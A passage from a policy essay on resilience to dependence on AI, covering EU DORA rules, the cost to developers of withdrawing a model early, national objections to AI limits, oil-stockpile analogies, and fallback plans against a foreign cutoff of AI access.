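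The disadvantage largely disappears if every competitor has to meet the same requirement, which DORA is meant to ensure for financial firms in the EU. The problem is harder for developers, because withdrawing a model can cost them far more than 0.44% of revenue. O'Brien and colleagues worry that a company that withdraws a model early will fall behind less careful competitors, and they suggest industry standards, regulation or financial incentives to prevent this.

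Countries raise the same objection, as in the argument about Britain and American superintelligence that Hale reported. It is a serious objection to broad limits on AI, because a country that kept AI out of its factories and laboratories could fall well behind. But it is much weaker against drills, exit plans and spare staff, which let a country use as much AI as its rivals at a slightly higher cost. Similarly, oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency have to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. They pay for the storage every year, but the requirement doesn't limit how much oil they use.

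Fallbacks also protect a country if a foreign government cuts off its access to AI, as happened with the American order of June 2026. A country that could manage for a month without American models would be better off the next time that happened, even if the models were perfectly safe.
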